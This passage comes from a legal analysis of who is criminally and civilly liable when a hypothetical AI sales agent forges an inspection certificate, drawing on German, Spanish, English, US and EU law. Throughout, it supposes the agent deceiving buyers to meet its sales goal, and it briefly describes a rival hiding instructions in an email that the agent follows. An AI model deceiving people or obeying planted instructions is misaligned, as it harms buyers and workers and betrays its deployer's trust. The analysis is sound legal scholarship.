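The dealer had told the sales agent to raise sales, and the agent forged the certificate to close one, so it was not on such a frolic. An agent that deceives people to achieve its assigned goal has chosen an unwanted means, but it is still pursuing that goal. Unintended deception often has this form, so the idea of a frolic would rarely relieve a deployer of responsibility.

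### Why the agent's status matters less than it seems

Gleß and Weigend would hold operators responsible even if agents someday formed a will of their own, as long as nobody could punish the agents. They argue that otherwise even the most serious injuries might have no criminal consequences. This reason is not convincing by itself, because the lack of another culprit does not make someone guilty, just as nobody is criminally to blame when lightning kills a walker.

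The exception for safety rules is a better reason. Suppose the agent were a human salesman, fully responsible for his actions, and the dealer knew he had forged documents in 3% of his sales. A duty to check his documents would exist to stop him from forging them. If he then forged a certificate and a worker got hurt, his free decision would not relieve the dealer of responsibility, just as the son's decision did not relieve the father in Winnenden. Arguing that the agent is a person therefore does not help the dealer if the precaution he omitted was meant to stop the agent from deceiving people.

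Gleß and Weigend discuss another argument against holding developers or deployers responsible, which treats the agent's act as a natural event, like a branch falling on a walker during a storm. But a walker can see the storm and stay at home, whereas a forged certificate works only because the buyer sees nothing wrong with it.

### A third category between person and thing

Some writers think the debate is stuck because criminal law recognises only persons and things. The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime* project would place AI agents in between. Agents could commit crimes intentionally but, like children or people with a mental impairment, would not be culpable. The project also argues that an agent differs from a child in an important way, because people can intervene in its decision-making beforehand. A developer could, for example, build in a mechanism that deters the agent from breaking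 the law, much as the threat of a fine deters a calculating human.

The proposal is consistent. It explains why the humans behind an agent remain responsible when it chooses to deceive someone, since a being that cannot be culpable cannot relieve them of responsibility. But a court can reach the same result more simply by calling the agent a tool. The third category is more useful for working out what the humans should have done, because an agent, unlike a hammer, might need a mechanism that keeps it within the law.

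*Three Criminal Responsibility Paradigms for Artificial Intelligence Agency*, a dissertation project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, explores whether AI agents could themselves be criminally responsible. It quotes Hart's criticism that strict utilitarians see people as merely "alterable, predictable, curable or manipulable things". According to the project, this is a bad description of people but a good one of AI agents.

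Agents are predictable only in the statistical sense. "Alterable" describes them better, but it strengthens the case against the humans, because the easier it is to change an agent's behaviour, the less excuse people have if they knew about a problem and left the agent as it was.

Navarro-Dolmestch calls the members of the middle category *actuantes*, roughly "things that act". Navarro-Dolmestch argues that making machines full subjects of criminal law would violate human dignity, but that treating them as mere objects ignores their ability to choose between courses of action. A smart gun that a person holds but that decides by itself when to fire illustrates the difficulty. The new category is meant to help courts recognise the machine as a source of danger that a human failed to counteract, which might make more omissions punishable. Future research still has to work out how it would change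 the existing rules.

The boundary of the *actuante* category is unconvincing. Navarro-Dolmestch bases it on the properties of intelligent machines, but reclassifies a machine as an object if someone gives it an unlawful purpose. A sales agent would then be an *actuante* if an honest dealer used it but an object if a fraudster did, even though its properties were the same.

This view is also in tension with a companion article, *Inteligencia artificial como «actuante» en el derecho penal* (Navarro-Dolmestch, 2025), which favours treating a person who uses an AI's abilities as an indirect perpetrator, meaning someone who commits a crime through another. If the machine is an object in such a case, the person should be a direct perpetrator, like someone who fires a normal gun. Neither label helps with unintended deception, because both require a human who wants the crime to happen.

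According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no court has yet ruled on an agent's act as such. Judges have therefore not had to choose between these accounts, and they may never need to in negligence cases.

### Four people who might step in

Human beings can take over responsibility, so their decisions are more likely than an AI agent's to break the link. Whether a person's decision does so usually depends on what that person knew and wanted.

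The dealer's own free decision may also break the link between the developer and the harm. If he forgets to switch on the document check, his carelessness does not relieve a developer that has also broken a duty of responsibility for the harm. If he removes a filter because he wants the agent to forge certificates, the forgeries are attributed to him instead of the developer. A dealer who removes the filter only because it slows down sales is a harder case. He acts deliberately but does not aim at the harm, so on the prevailing view he probably does not relieve the developer either. If the developer should have made the filter difficult to remove because customers often remove it, even a dealer who wants forgeries might not relieve the developer.

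A salesperson who monitors the chats and ignores a warning that a certificate matches nothing in the files is careless, and this carelessness does not relieve the dealer of responsibility. It makes little difference if the salesperson recognises the forgery and keeps quiet to earn a commission. He may then be guilty of an offence himself, but he has only let an existing danger continue, not created a new one. *Operational Agency* adds a protection for users whose agents set further agents to work. If the developer's design keeps the user from seeing what these further agents do, the user's failure to step in cannot relieve the developer, because that failure is a foreseeable consequence of the design.

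An outsider might also manipulate the agent. If a rival of the dealer hides an instruction in an email, and the agent follows it and sends out forged certificates, the rival intended the deception and is responsible for it. Under the approach in *Operational Agency*, a malicious instruction can displace the developer's liability, although a developer that negligently built a tool so easy to exploit may still have to contribute.

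Under German law, as in the Winnenden case, attribution would depend on whether the dealer or the developer had broken a rule meant to keep out people like the rival. If the dealer knew that his agent obeyed instructions in any email and still let it send certificates, the rival exploited a weakness that the dealer should have fixed. If the rival defeated state-of-the-art protections, neither the dealer nor the developer broke such a rule, and the rival alone is to blame.

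The last person is a reviewer who approves the false certificate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that such a reviewer can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone". A human with little control can absorb the blame for a failing system, as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. The reviewer absorbs the blame in this way unless the records show what she was able to see.

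Suppose the reviewer sees only the agent's certificate and has ten seconds to approve it. She is hardly deciding whether it is genuine, and her click should not relieve anyone of responsibility. If she also has the dealer's original file and enough time to compare the two, she may be careless, but carelessness does not break the link. The dealer's better defence would be that a well-equipped reviewer kept the risk within permitted limits, so he could rely on her. Her approval becomes a free decision to deceive only if she knows the certificate is false. Even then, the dealer may remain responsible if he had reason to distrust her.

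### When victims endanger themselves

The buyer had to transfer the €40,000 because the agent could not take it from the buyer's account. In other areas of criminal law, a victim's own contribution can relieve everyone else of liability under the principle of responsible self-endangerment.

The leading case is the BGH's heroin syringe judgment of 1984 (BGHSt 32, 262). A man had heroin but could not get syringes, so an acquaintance bought some for him. Both injected the heroin, and the man who had provided it died. The BGH overturned the acquaintance's conviction for negligent killing. It reasoned that German law did not punish helping someone who freely chose suicide, so it would be inconsistent to punish someone who had only helped another person take a risk. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords similarly quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a heroin syringe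 for someone else, because the user had freely chosen to inject himself.

According to Kunovic and colleagues, the German principle does not protect a person who understands the danger much better than the victim or who controls the victim's will. It therefore usually does not protect someone who deceives the victim. In the Sirius case of 1983, a man convinced a woman that he came from the star Sirius and that she would wake up in a new body if she dropped a hairdryer into her bath. She survived, and the BGH upheld his conviction for attempted murder. She had acted with her own hands, but she did not know that she was about to kill herself.

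That man lied on purpose, whereas nobody at the dealer's firm did. But the victim's freedom depends on what the victim knows, not on whether anyone meant to mislead them. The BGH made this clear in 2009, in a case where a man supplied heroin that he and the user both believed was cocaine. The user died, and the court considered the supplier guilty of negligent killing, because the user had accepted the risks of cocaine but not those of heroin, and the supplier should have noticed the mix-up. The dealer with the agent is in a similar position. He did not know that this certificate was false, but unlike the buyer, he knew that his agent produced false ones.

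The dealer could have removed this advantage by telling buyers what he knew. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would not be enough, but it might be enough to warn buyers that the agent had invented certificates in tests and that they should confirm each one with the inspector. A buyer who read that warning and paid without checking would have knowingly risked his own money. Few dealers would want to publish such a warning, so switching on the document check is probably the more attractive precaution.

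### Sufficient deception in Spanish law

Spanish law makes the victim's carelessness part of the definition of fraud. Article 248 of the Criminal Code requires *engaño bastante*, a deception sufficient to cause an error in another person and lead them to give up property to their own or someone else's loss. Camba Diéguez's master's thesis, *Los deberes de autoprotección de la víctima como defensa*, describes this requirement as the border between careless victims and schemes that deserve punishment. The Code does not define the term, so the courts have had to define it.

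Spanish courts use objective imputation in deception cases. In a 2024 ruling, the provincial court of A Coruña, following several Supreme Court decisions, required a deception sufficient to create an impermissible risk to the victim's property. The court combined an objective standard, how perceptive an average citizen is, with a subjective one, what the particular victim was able to understand. The loss must then be the realisation of that risk. The Supreme Court has also required that the scheme appear serious and real.

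The subjective standard is important for AI agents because they can adapt a lie to the person they are talking to. A story that would not fool the average citizen may fool someone whose worries the agent has learned about during the chat. A purely objective standard would leave this person unprotected.

The idea that victims must protect themselves can also be taken too far. A company might argue that everybody now knows AI makes things up, so it is careless to believe an agent. If courts accepted this, deception would become less punishable as it became more common. German law is less open to the argument because the prevailing view is that even a gullible person can be a victim of fraud.

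The forged inspection certificate would probably count as sufficient deception in Spain, because even a careful buyer relies on such documents. The answer might be different if the certificate had a future date, or if the buyer was an experienced mechanic who had already noticed that the machine did not match the description. Even if the deception was sufficient, the dealer would not be a fraudster, because he did not intend it.

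### The buyer's payment and the worker's injury

In the money variant, the buyer's decision to pay does not relieve the dealer. The buyer accepted the ordinary risk of overpaying for a used machine, but not the risk that the inspection had never happened. Under this test, the €15,000 loss therefore remains attributable to the dealer. It also remains attributable to a developer that knew about the forgeries and kept quiet, because the dealer's failure to use the check was careless and not an attempt to cheat anyone.

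In the injury variant, two people could have noticed the missing guard. The buyer put the machine into operation. If he trusted the certificate and did not look closely, he was at most careless, so both he and the dealer may be liable. If he saw that the guard was missing and ran the machine anyway to meet a deadline, a court could reasonably attribute the injury to him and not to the dealer. A false certificate is dangerous because people believe it, and the buyer no longer believed it when he ran the machine.

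The worker did not choose the machine and had probably never seen the certificate. Even if he noticed the missing guard, he freely endangered himself only if he understood the danger and could have refused to work without fearing for his job. A warning from the dealer to the buyer would not change this, because the buyer can accept a risk to his own money but not the risk of a crushed hand on his employee's behalf.

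## What fraud and negligence offences require beyond imputation

Even if the €15,000 loss is attributed to the dealer, he has committed a crime only if his conduct meets the rest of an offence's definition. For fraud, a prosecutor must also prove what he knew and wanted.

### The elements of fraud

Section 263 of the German Criminal Code applies to anyone who damages another person's assets "by causing or maintaining an error under false pretences" or by distorting or suppressing facts (English translation on juris). The offender must also intend to obtain an unlawful financial benefit. The usual maximum is five years in prison. Courts and scholars also read into the text a requirement that the victim give up property because of the error.

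| Element | What it requires | In the money variant |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A false statement about facts, or silence despite a duty to speak | The certificate reports an inspection that never happened |
| Error | The victim believes the statement | The buyer thinks the machine passed |
| Disposal of property | The victim gives something up because of the error | He pays €40,000 |
| Loss | The victim's assets are worth less afterwards | He gets a machine worth €25,000 |
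| Intent | The offender knows of all this and wants it, or at least accepts it | Nobody at the dealer's firm knew of the certificate |
| Aim of unlawful enrichment | The offender acts to gain a benefit that mirrors the loss and to which there is no right | The dealer wanted to profit from sales |

Fraud requires deception about a fact, such as whether an inspector examined the machine. A sales agent that calls the machine a bargain is only giving an opinion. Completed fraud also requires a loss, and the buyer would normally have suffered none if the machine had been worth €40,000 despite the forged certificate.

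### Whose deception is it?

Only a human being can commit fraud under German law, so the dealer is guilty only if he himself deceived the buyer, even though he never wrote to the buyer. Such deception is easy to show when someone sets up a machine to mislead people. In 2014 the BGH upheld fraud convictions over "ping" calls, in which computers rang mobile phones briefly and hung up so that the owners would call back an expensive number. The defendants had planned for the owners to believe, falsely, that somebody wanted to talk to them.

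Contract law attributes statements more readily than criminal law does. In a 2012 case about an online flight booking, the BGH held that a declaration generated by a computer system counts as the declaration of whoever uses the system. The buyer could cite this to hold the dealer to the promise of an inspected machine. But contract law makes the dealer responsible for the statement whether or not he knew about it, so a criminal court cannot infer from that responsibility that he knew.

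Some scholars think that deceiving someone requires awareness that the statement is false, in which case the dealer deceived nobody. Others would treat running the agent as deceptive conduct and consider his ignorance when assessing intent. Either way, a dealer who had no idea that his agent forged documents is not guilty of fraud.

### Why careless deception is not fraud

Under section 15 of the Criminal Code, negligence is punishable only where a statute expressly provides for it. Section 263 does not mention negligence, so German law has no offence of negligent fraud. Under section 16, people lack intent if they are unaware of a fact that belongs to the offence. The offences of forging documents or data also require intent. The money variant may therefore involve no offence, even though the loss is attributable to the dealer.

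The legislature's choice is defensible. Careless false statements are common in business, such as when a salesman misreads a data sheet, and compensation can usually repair a financial loss but not an injury like a crushed hand.

In the injury variant, negligent bodily harm under section 229 is enough. Prosecutors normally need a request from the injured person, but section 230 lets them proceed without one if they see a special public interest. If the worker dies, the offence becomes negligent killing and the maximum sentence rises from three years to five. Deception only explains how the danger reached the worker. It is not an element of either offence, so the prosecutor would not need to prove that the agent deceived anyone rather than made a mistake.

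### The dealer who knows the forgery rate

The dealer in the invented case had seen the 3% figure, so a prosecutor could argue that he acted with conditional intent. This is the lowest form of intent in German law, and it means seeing a result as possible and accepting it. Sachoulidou stresses that even this form requires both knowledge and will. Someone who sees the danger but seriously trusts that nothing will happen is only negligent.

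The leading case, from 1955, shows that a person can "accept" a result without liking it. Two men planned to rob an acquaintance and decided against choking him with a leather strap, because it might kill him. They hit him with a sandbag instead. When the sandbag burst, they used the strap after all, and he died. The BGH found conditional intent to kill because the men had gone ahead for the sake of their goal, even though they would have preferred him to live. A dealer's preference for honest sales is therefore not a defence by itself.

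What the dealer foresaw depends on whether a court looks at one sale or at many. For fraud he must foresee a loss as well as a false document. If one forgery in ten costs the buyer money, as assumed earlier, the chance of a loss in any one sale is only 0.3%. Over a thousand independent sales, the chance that at least one buyer loses money is

1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 95%.

A dealer could reasonably trust that all would go well with one customer, but not with a thousand. The larger number seems the better basis for judging him, because he decided once to run the agent without the check, not separately for each buyer. He does not need to know who the victim will be, just as someone who leaves a bomb on a train does not.

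However, if near-certainty of loss were enough for intent, any sufficiently large company would be committing fraud. A platform with ten million sales a year and one harmful lie per million sales, for example, would almost certainly cause a loss. A court therefore also has to consider whether the people in charge accepted the losses and whether the remaining risk was permitted.

Sachoulidou cites Beck's doubt that a general awareness of possible damage is enough for intent. That doubt should help a dealer who has only read that AI agents sometimes lie, but it helps him less if he has measured forgeries in his own tests, because he then knows what kind of lie to expect and how it would make him money.

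Whether he accepted the losses depends on the circumstances. It counts against him that he could have run the check and that every successful forgery increased his sales. It would help him if he had forbidden the agent to create documents and honestly believed this had solved the problem. In civil cases, the BGH treats a used-car dealer as fraudulent if he assures a buyer, without any basis, that a car has never been in an accident. Sending out unchecked certificates from an agent with a known record of forgery is similar, although a criminal court would have to establish intent for itself.

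The prosecutor can probably prove that the dealer aimed at enrichment. He wanted the proceeds of every sale, and it is enough that he accepted that some of the money would not rightfully be his. The developer's usage fees, however, do not correspond to the buyer's loss, so a prosecutor would have to show that someone at the developer acted in order to enrich the dealer.

The dealer could be convicted of fraud on these facts, but a conviction is far from certain. If the prosecutor proved intent, the one in six chance that the check would have missed the certificate would matter less, because attempted fraud is also punishable and does not require a completed loss attributable to the dealer.

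### Is imputation really a question of intent?

Armin Kaufmann's objection that objective imputation is superfluous for intentional offences comes from finalism, which Hans Welzel developed from the 1930s. Welzel saw human action as steering events towards a goal, which makes intent part of the wrongful act. On this theory, the uncle who sends his nephew into a thunderstorm is not a murderer because he cannot steer the lightning. He wishes for his nephew's death but does not intend it, so a separate test of forbidden risk adds nothing.

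Roxin replied, in an essay for a volume in Kaufmann's memory, that the content of the uncle's thoughts does not explain his innocence, because he imagined exactly what happened. He lacks an intent to kill only because what he imagined, a fatal accident of nature, is not legally a killing. A court must therefore know what counts as a killing before it can ask whether he intended one.

Known error rates support Roxin better than the lightning example does. Suppose the dealer takes every precaution the law demands and knows that a few buyers in a thousand will still receive false delivery estimates and lose money. He foresees the losses and carries on for profit, so it is hard to deny that he accepts them. Yet if this made him a fraudster, nobody could lawfully run an imperfect agent. The convincing reason to acquit him is that the law permits the remaining risk, whatever his state of mind.

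Finalists can reach the same result through Welzel's social adequacy, which excludes conduct within the normal order of social life. But social adequacy is also an objective limit, so Kaufmann's claim that intent alone decides such cases seems wrong. The dispute makes no difference for a dealer who never expected a forgery, because he lacks intent on either view.

### Silence after the lie comes to light

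Suppose the dealer finds the forged certificate among the agent's sent messages on Monday, and the buyer is due to pay on Friday. The dealer now knows that the buyer is mistaken and is about to lose money. Section 13 punishes a failure to act only if the person was legally responsible for preventing the result. Dangerous earlier conduct can create that responsibility, and running the agent without the check was such conduct. Because he created an impermissible risk, the dealer must warn the buyer, although creating the risk does not by itself make him guilty of fraud. If he keeps quiet to secure the sale, he probably commits fraud by omission.

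Kızılırmak reasons similarly about insult, which is also punishable only if intentional. If Google's Gemini insulted users and the company deliberately let it continue, liability for intentional insult could arise, though a court would still have to identify the responsible individuals. In another example, the driver of a partly self-driving car notices that it is about to hit a pedestrian, recognises the pedestrian as an old enemy and chooses not to brake. The driver did not plan the danger the car created, but choosing to let the car hit the pedestrian is intentional killing by omission.

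If the dealer discovers the forgery only after the buyer has paid, he can no longer prevent the original loss. But the buyer may be entitled to get money back and not claim it because he still trusts the certificate. A prosecutor could argue that the dealer's silence causes a new loss equal to the value of the unused claim. This argument is less certain than the one about silence before payment, because the claim may keep its full value until the buyer learns the truth.

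Fraud by omission applies only to lies that somebody discovers, which gives companies a reason not to look for them. But if a dealer stopped reading the agent's messages after the first complaint, a court could treat this as evidence that he expected to find more forgeries.

### Computer fraud and indirect perpetration

Computer fraud, under section 263a, fits the invented case poorly, even though an AI agent is involved. The offence covers people who cause a loss by influencing the result of data processing, for instance by feeding in false data. The legislature created it for cases where the offender tricks a machine and no human falls into error. In the invented case, a human buyer makes the payment himself.

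Computer fraud would fit better if the buyer had a purchasing agent that read the forged certificate and paid automatically. Ordinary fraud would then fail because no human believed the lie. Computer fraud would still require intent and the aim of enrichment. Section 263a also punishes people who produce programs for committing computer fraud, but a developer of a general-purpose model does not build it for that.

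Another possible route is indirect perpetration. Section 25 punishes a person who commits an offence "through another", such as someone who gets a child to put a drug in a drink. According to Kızılırmak, the idea of applying this to AI goes back to the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, who in 2010 compared an AI system to an innocent agent, a person who carries out the act without being criminally responsible. Some supporters apply the idea only to simple systems that depend completely on the user, and others only to advanced systems with something like a will.

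Kızılırmak rejects indirect perpetration for both. An indirect perpetrator dominates another person's will, and current AI systems have no will to dominate. Under the prevailing reading, "another" must also be a human being. The idea is also unnecessary, because someone who deliberately uses an AI system to commit a crime is already a direct perpetrator. If programmers left all data about pavements out of a self-driving car's training so that it would hit pedestrians, they would be liable for an ordinary intentional offence.

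For unintended deception, the more important obstacle is that an indirect perpetrator needs intent covering every element of the offence. Even if a court accepted the sales agent as "another", the doctrine could attribute only the agent's conduct to the dealer, who would still lack intent because he didn't know about the forgery.

### Offences that punish gross carelessness

A few property and economic offences do not require intent. Under section 264, a person who recklessly gives a public authority false information relevant to a subsidy can face up to three years in prison. Recklessness in German law means gross carelessness. If the dealer had his agent fill in a grant application and submitted it without reading it, and the agent had invented the figures, he could be guilty even though he believed the application was accurate. The criminal law therefore protects the state better against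 careless falsehoods than it protects the buyer of a machine.

Money laundering is the other example. Section 261 punishes someone who recklessly fails to recognise that money comes from an unlawful act, with a maximum sentence of two years. The Code defines an unlawful act as one that fulfils all the elements of a criminal provision. If a dealer receives €40,000 because of a forgery he should have noticed, but no human intended the fraud, the money does not come from a fraud. The result could be different if a salesperson had recognised the forgery and kept quiet to earn a commission. That might be fraud, and a dealer who recklessly failed to recognise it and kept the proceeds could then be liable for money laundering.

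### Fines for failed supervision

Section 30 of Germany's Regulatory Offences Act allows authorities to fine a company if someone in a leading position commits a crime or regulatory offence that breaches the company's duties or enriches it. Under section 130, an owner or manager who intentionally or negligently fails to supervise the business properly commits a regulatory offence, which can lead to a fine on the company under section 30. The fines can reach millions of euros.

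Failed supervision under section 130 requires no intent, but someone in the business must have broken one of the business's duties, and that breach must be punishable by a criminal penalty or a fine. In the money variant, no human committed fraud, so there is no fraud that supervision should have prevented. A court could not simply count the agent as a member of staff, because the ban on extending punishment by analogy also covers regulatory offences. The missing intent therefore rules out liability under section 130 too, unless the same events involved a punishable breach of some other duty.

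The injury variant is easier. If the managing director negligently caused the worker's injury, the company can face a fine directly. If a sales manager negligently caused it by leaving the check off, the managing director may have failed to supervise that manager. Section 130 requires only that proper supervision would have prevented the breach or made it much more difficult, which resembles Roxin's risk-increase theory. This lower standard applies only to the link between the supervision and the manager's offence, so the prosecutor still has to prove the offence itself, including that due care would have prevented the injury.

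The EU AI Act provides for fines that do not depend on a crime. The maximum fine for breaching the Article 5 ban on manipulative and deceptive systems is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For a small company such as the dealer's, the lower of the two applies. But the ban may not cover deception that no human intended.

### Compensation under contract and tort law

The buyer may be able to get money back without a criminal conviction. If the certificate became part of the agreement, a machine that never passed the inspection is defective under German sales law. The buyer may then be able to reduce the price or withdraw from the contract, even if the dealer was not at fault. He can also seek damages if the dealer negligently gave him false information during the negotiations.

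The buyer has no contract with the developer, so he would normally have to sue it in tort, which has much the same gap as criminal law. Section 823 of the Civil Code protects body, health and property against negligence, but property here means particular things, not wealth in general. The buyer's €15,000 is a pure economic loss because it does not result from an injury or damage to something he owns. To recover it in tort, he would usually have to prove fraud or another form of intentional harm. The worker can sue over the injury on the basis of negligence alone.

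### The new product liability rules

Product liability does not require proof of fault. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). The Bundestag passed the German legislation in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and it covers apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

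The directive does not cover purely financial loss. Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, the destruction or corruption of data, and the losses that follow from them. Recital 24 expressly provides that pure economic loss alone does not trigger liability. The buyer therefore cannot use the directive to recover his €15,000. A company that bought the machine would have no claim in any case, because the directive compensates only natural persons.

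The worker's injury is covered damage, but he would still have to show that a product was defective. The directive excludes information from its definition of a product. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice held, under the previous directive, that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed health advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that the forged certificate is also just bad information. The worker could answer that the agent is the defective product and that its defect caused harm through the certificate. The new directive supports this answer by recognising that software can cause damage through its execution, but courts have not settled the point.

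If the worker succeeds on this point, the directive helps him considerably:

- Both companies may be liable. A dealer who built the agent for his own use can count as its manufacturer, and the developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. The developer can defend itself by proving that the dealer's design or instructions caused the defect.
- The worker can demand relevant evidence if his claim is plausible. If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the companies may then try to rebut the presumption. The 83% chance that the check would have stopped the certificate, too low for a criminal conviction, could be quite enough here.
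- The buyer's carelessness in overlooking the missing guard does not reduce the worker's claim, because an act or omission by a third party does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.
- A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. After the experiments of recent years, this would be a difficult argument for an agent that lies to make sales.

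An agent that the dealer deployed in the summer of 2026 falls under the older rules, which did not expressly include software. Later replacing its underlying model might bring it under the new rules, if the change is substantial enough to make the agent essentially a new product.

### Proposals for new endangerment offences

Lawmakers could also punish the creation of danger, whether or not a deception causes harm. Kızılırmak notes that German law has special provisions for negligently endangering the public with explosives or nuclear energy, and considers a similar offence for placing dangerous products on the market. Sachoulidou compares new endangerment offences with reliance on permitted risk and favours regulation.

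Such an offence would cover some of the cases that fraud does not if it applied to danger to property as well as to life and health. The legislature could, for example, punish a deployer who knows that an agent deceives customers and is grossly careless in running it without an available safeguard. A prosecutor would not have to prove that the dealer accepted any buyer's loss, or that the check would have caught a particular certificate.

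The Criminal Code already contains models for both changes. Capital investment fraud, under section 264a, punishes false statements in prospectuses for investors even if nobody believes them or loses money, though it requires intent. Subsidy fraud also punishes gross carelessness. An offence for deceptive agents would have to combine both changes, which would make it unusually broad.

One can fairly object that the new offence would treat an employer more harshly for an AI agent than for a careless human salesman who makes the same false statement. But an agent can repeat the same kind of lie in thousands of conversations, and its deployer can often measure and limit the danger beforehand. These differences justify a narrow offence for people who know of a serious problem and ignore an available remedy, but not one that covers everyone whose agent sometimes says something false. For less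 serious failures, a fine on the company would be more proportionate.

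## Approaches that start from a guilty mind

The dealer's state of mind comes up only at the fifth step of the German analysis. English and American lawyers usually divide a crime into a guilty act and a guilty mind, and in fraud cases they argue mostly about the mind. When the deception is unintended, the guilty mind is the weakest part of the prosecutor's case, since nobody at the dealer's firm or the developer knew about the certificate.

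### Four levels of culpability

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962) is a draft that many American states have used for their own criminal codes. It distinguishes four mental states, which for the result of an act come to this:

- Purpose: the person aims at the result.
- Knowledge: the person is practically certain that the result will follow.
- Recklessness: the person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result and ignores it.
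- Negligence: the person is not aware of such a risk but should be.

For recklessness and negligence, the conduct must also be a gross deviation from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do. Carelessness that would justify damages is therefore often not enough for a conviction.

The dealer in the invented case did not aim to cause an injury and was not practically certain of one, but he had seen the 3% figure, so he was probably reckless. A dealer who had never tested his agent would at most be negligent. Under the Code, recklessly injuring someone is assault, but negligently doing so is assault only if it involves a deadly weapon. The second dealer would therefore go free if the worker lost a hand, though he could be guilty of negligent homicide if the worker died. Section 229 of the German Criminal Code covers both dealers.

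In another respect the Code is stricter than German law, because it punishes anyone who recklessly puts another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is harmed. A prosecutor who brought this charge would not have to prove that the document check would have stopped this particular certificate.

English law offers a simpler route. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a business that supplies a machine for use at work must make sure, as far as reasonably practicable, that it is safe. Breaching this duty is an offence even if nobody knew about the defect. The dealer could be convicted for selling a machine without a guard, and the prosecutor would need to say little about the agent.

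### Fraud when no human lied

In the money variant, an American federal prosecutor would probably consider wire fraud, which covers schemes to defraud that use electronic communications and carries up to 20 years in prison. The offence is broader than German fraud in some ways. The Supreme Court held in *Neder* (1999) that the victim need not have relied on the lie or lost anything, and in *Kousisis* (2025) that the defendant need not have wanted to cause a financial loss. A dealer who knowingly sent a false certificate could be guilty even if the machine was worth the full €40,000.

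But wire fraud requires specific intent, meaning the defendant must aim to deceive someone in order to get money or property. No human could have planned a scheme around a lie that no human knew of. Some federal appeals courts let a jury infer the intent from reckless indifference to the truth. Those courts had in mind people who make a statement without caring whether it is true, and the dealer made no statement about this machine's inspection. A prosecutor could argue that he adopted in advance whatever his agent would send, but that would extend a rule that already favors prosecutors.

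The English offence comes closer to covering the dealer. Section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006 applies to people who dishonestly make a false representation, intending to gain by it, if they know that it "is, or might be" untrue. A dealer who has read the test results knows that any certificate from his agent might be untrue. The prosecutor would still have to show that the certificate was the dealer's representation and that ordinary people would consider his conduct dishonest. A dealer who knew nothing about forgeries is not guilty in England either.

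Securities fraud would matter if the agent also wrote to the dealer's investors and invented order figures. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that investors suing under the main antifraud rule must prove more than negligence. Appeals courts accept recklessness, but only if the danger of misleading investors was known or so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it. If nobody at the firm had any reason to suspect the figures, the investors' claim fails. The Securities and Exchange Commission could still bring a civil case under two other provisions, which require only negligence (*Aaron v. SEC*, 1980). A criminal conviction requires wilfulness.

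### Wilful blindness and the company's mind

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, people cannot escape liability by arranging not to know. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that the doctrine applies only if the defendant believes that a fact very probably exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

Whether the dealer meets the first condition depends, as with conditional intent, on whether a court looks at one sale or at many. A forgery was unlikely in any one sale, but over a hundred sales the chance of at least one was about 95%. So he could be wilfully blind to the fact that some of the sales involved forgeries, but hardly to the forgery in this particular sale. The second condition is harder to meet, because leaving a check off to save money is different from leaving it off to avoid finding out what the agent is doing.

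Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, would apply the doctrine of willful blindness fairly widely. They argue that courts may infer guilt when a company releases an opaque system into a high-risk field and declines to run available tests. This seems right for a developer that cancels a test because it fears the result. But if a developer never thought of testing, the inference treats negligence as knowledge, which the two conditions in *Global-Tech* should prevent.

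American law also convicts companies. Since *New York Central* (1909), federal courts have attributed an employee's crime to the company if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The invented case has no guilty employee. Some courts add up what several employees know, so if a tester knew about the forgeries and a sales manager knew that nobody checked the documents, the company would count as knowing both. It still would not have known about this certificate. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., also refused to combine employees' innocent pieces of information into the knowledge needed for a false claim against the government.

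England has tried to make such cases easier. Since September 2025, a large organisation has been guilty of an offence if a person associated with it commits fraud for its benefit and it had no reasonable procedures to prevent this. A human salesman's forgery would trigger the offence, but an AI agent's does not, because the agent is not a person.

### Opacity as the supposed cause

Yavar Bathaee argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that legal tests of intent and causation both fail when an AI system is opaque. The people behind the system may not know how it will pursue its goal, and no one can recover afterwards why it acted as it did, so courts can't establish intent. Causation often depends on what someone could foresee, and nobody can foresee the conduct of a system they don't understand. Bathaee rejects strict liability as too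 harsh, especially on small firms, and proposes a sliding scale: the less transparent and supervised a system is, the more courts should relax the two requirements and ask whether its owner was careless in deploying or supervising it.

Opacity is a smaller part of the problem than this suggests. Even if the sales agent had recorded its forgery in plain words, the dealer would still lack intent if nobody read the record before the sale. An expert can also still test causation by rerunning the conversation, despite the opacity.

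The sliding scale works better for compensation than for punishment. Relaxing the intent requirement for fraud would create an offence of negligent fraud. American federal courts have no power to create crimes, so a legislature would have to do this.

### Looking harder for a culpable human

Scholars have suggested several ways of closing the gap, and the most cautious still require a guilty mind but look for it in more places. One is innocent agency, the common-law relative of indirect perpetration. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* retells the old English case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. Knowing nothing of the poison, she passed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife was not.

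*Operational Agency* describes AI as the "quintessential" innocent agent. One American provision fits this description well, because it covers anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves, and its text does not require the intermediary to be a person. This removes one of the objections that German scholars raise, but the lack of intent remains a problem, because the dealer wanted to sell a machine, unlike Saunders, who wanted to kill.

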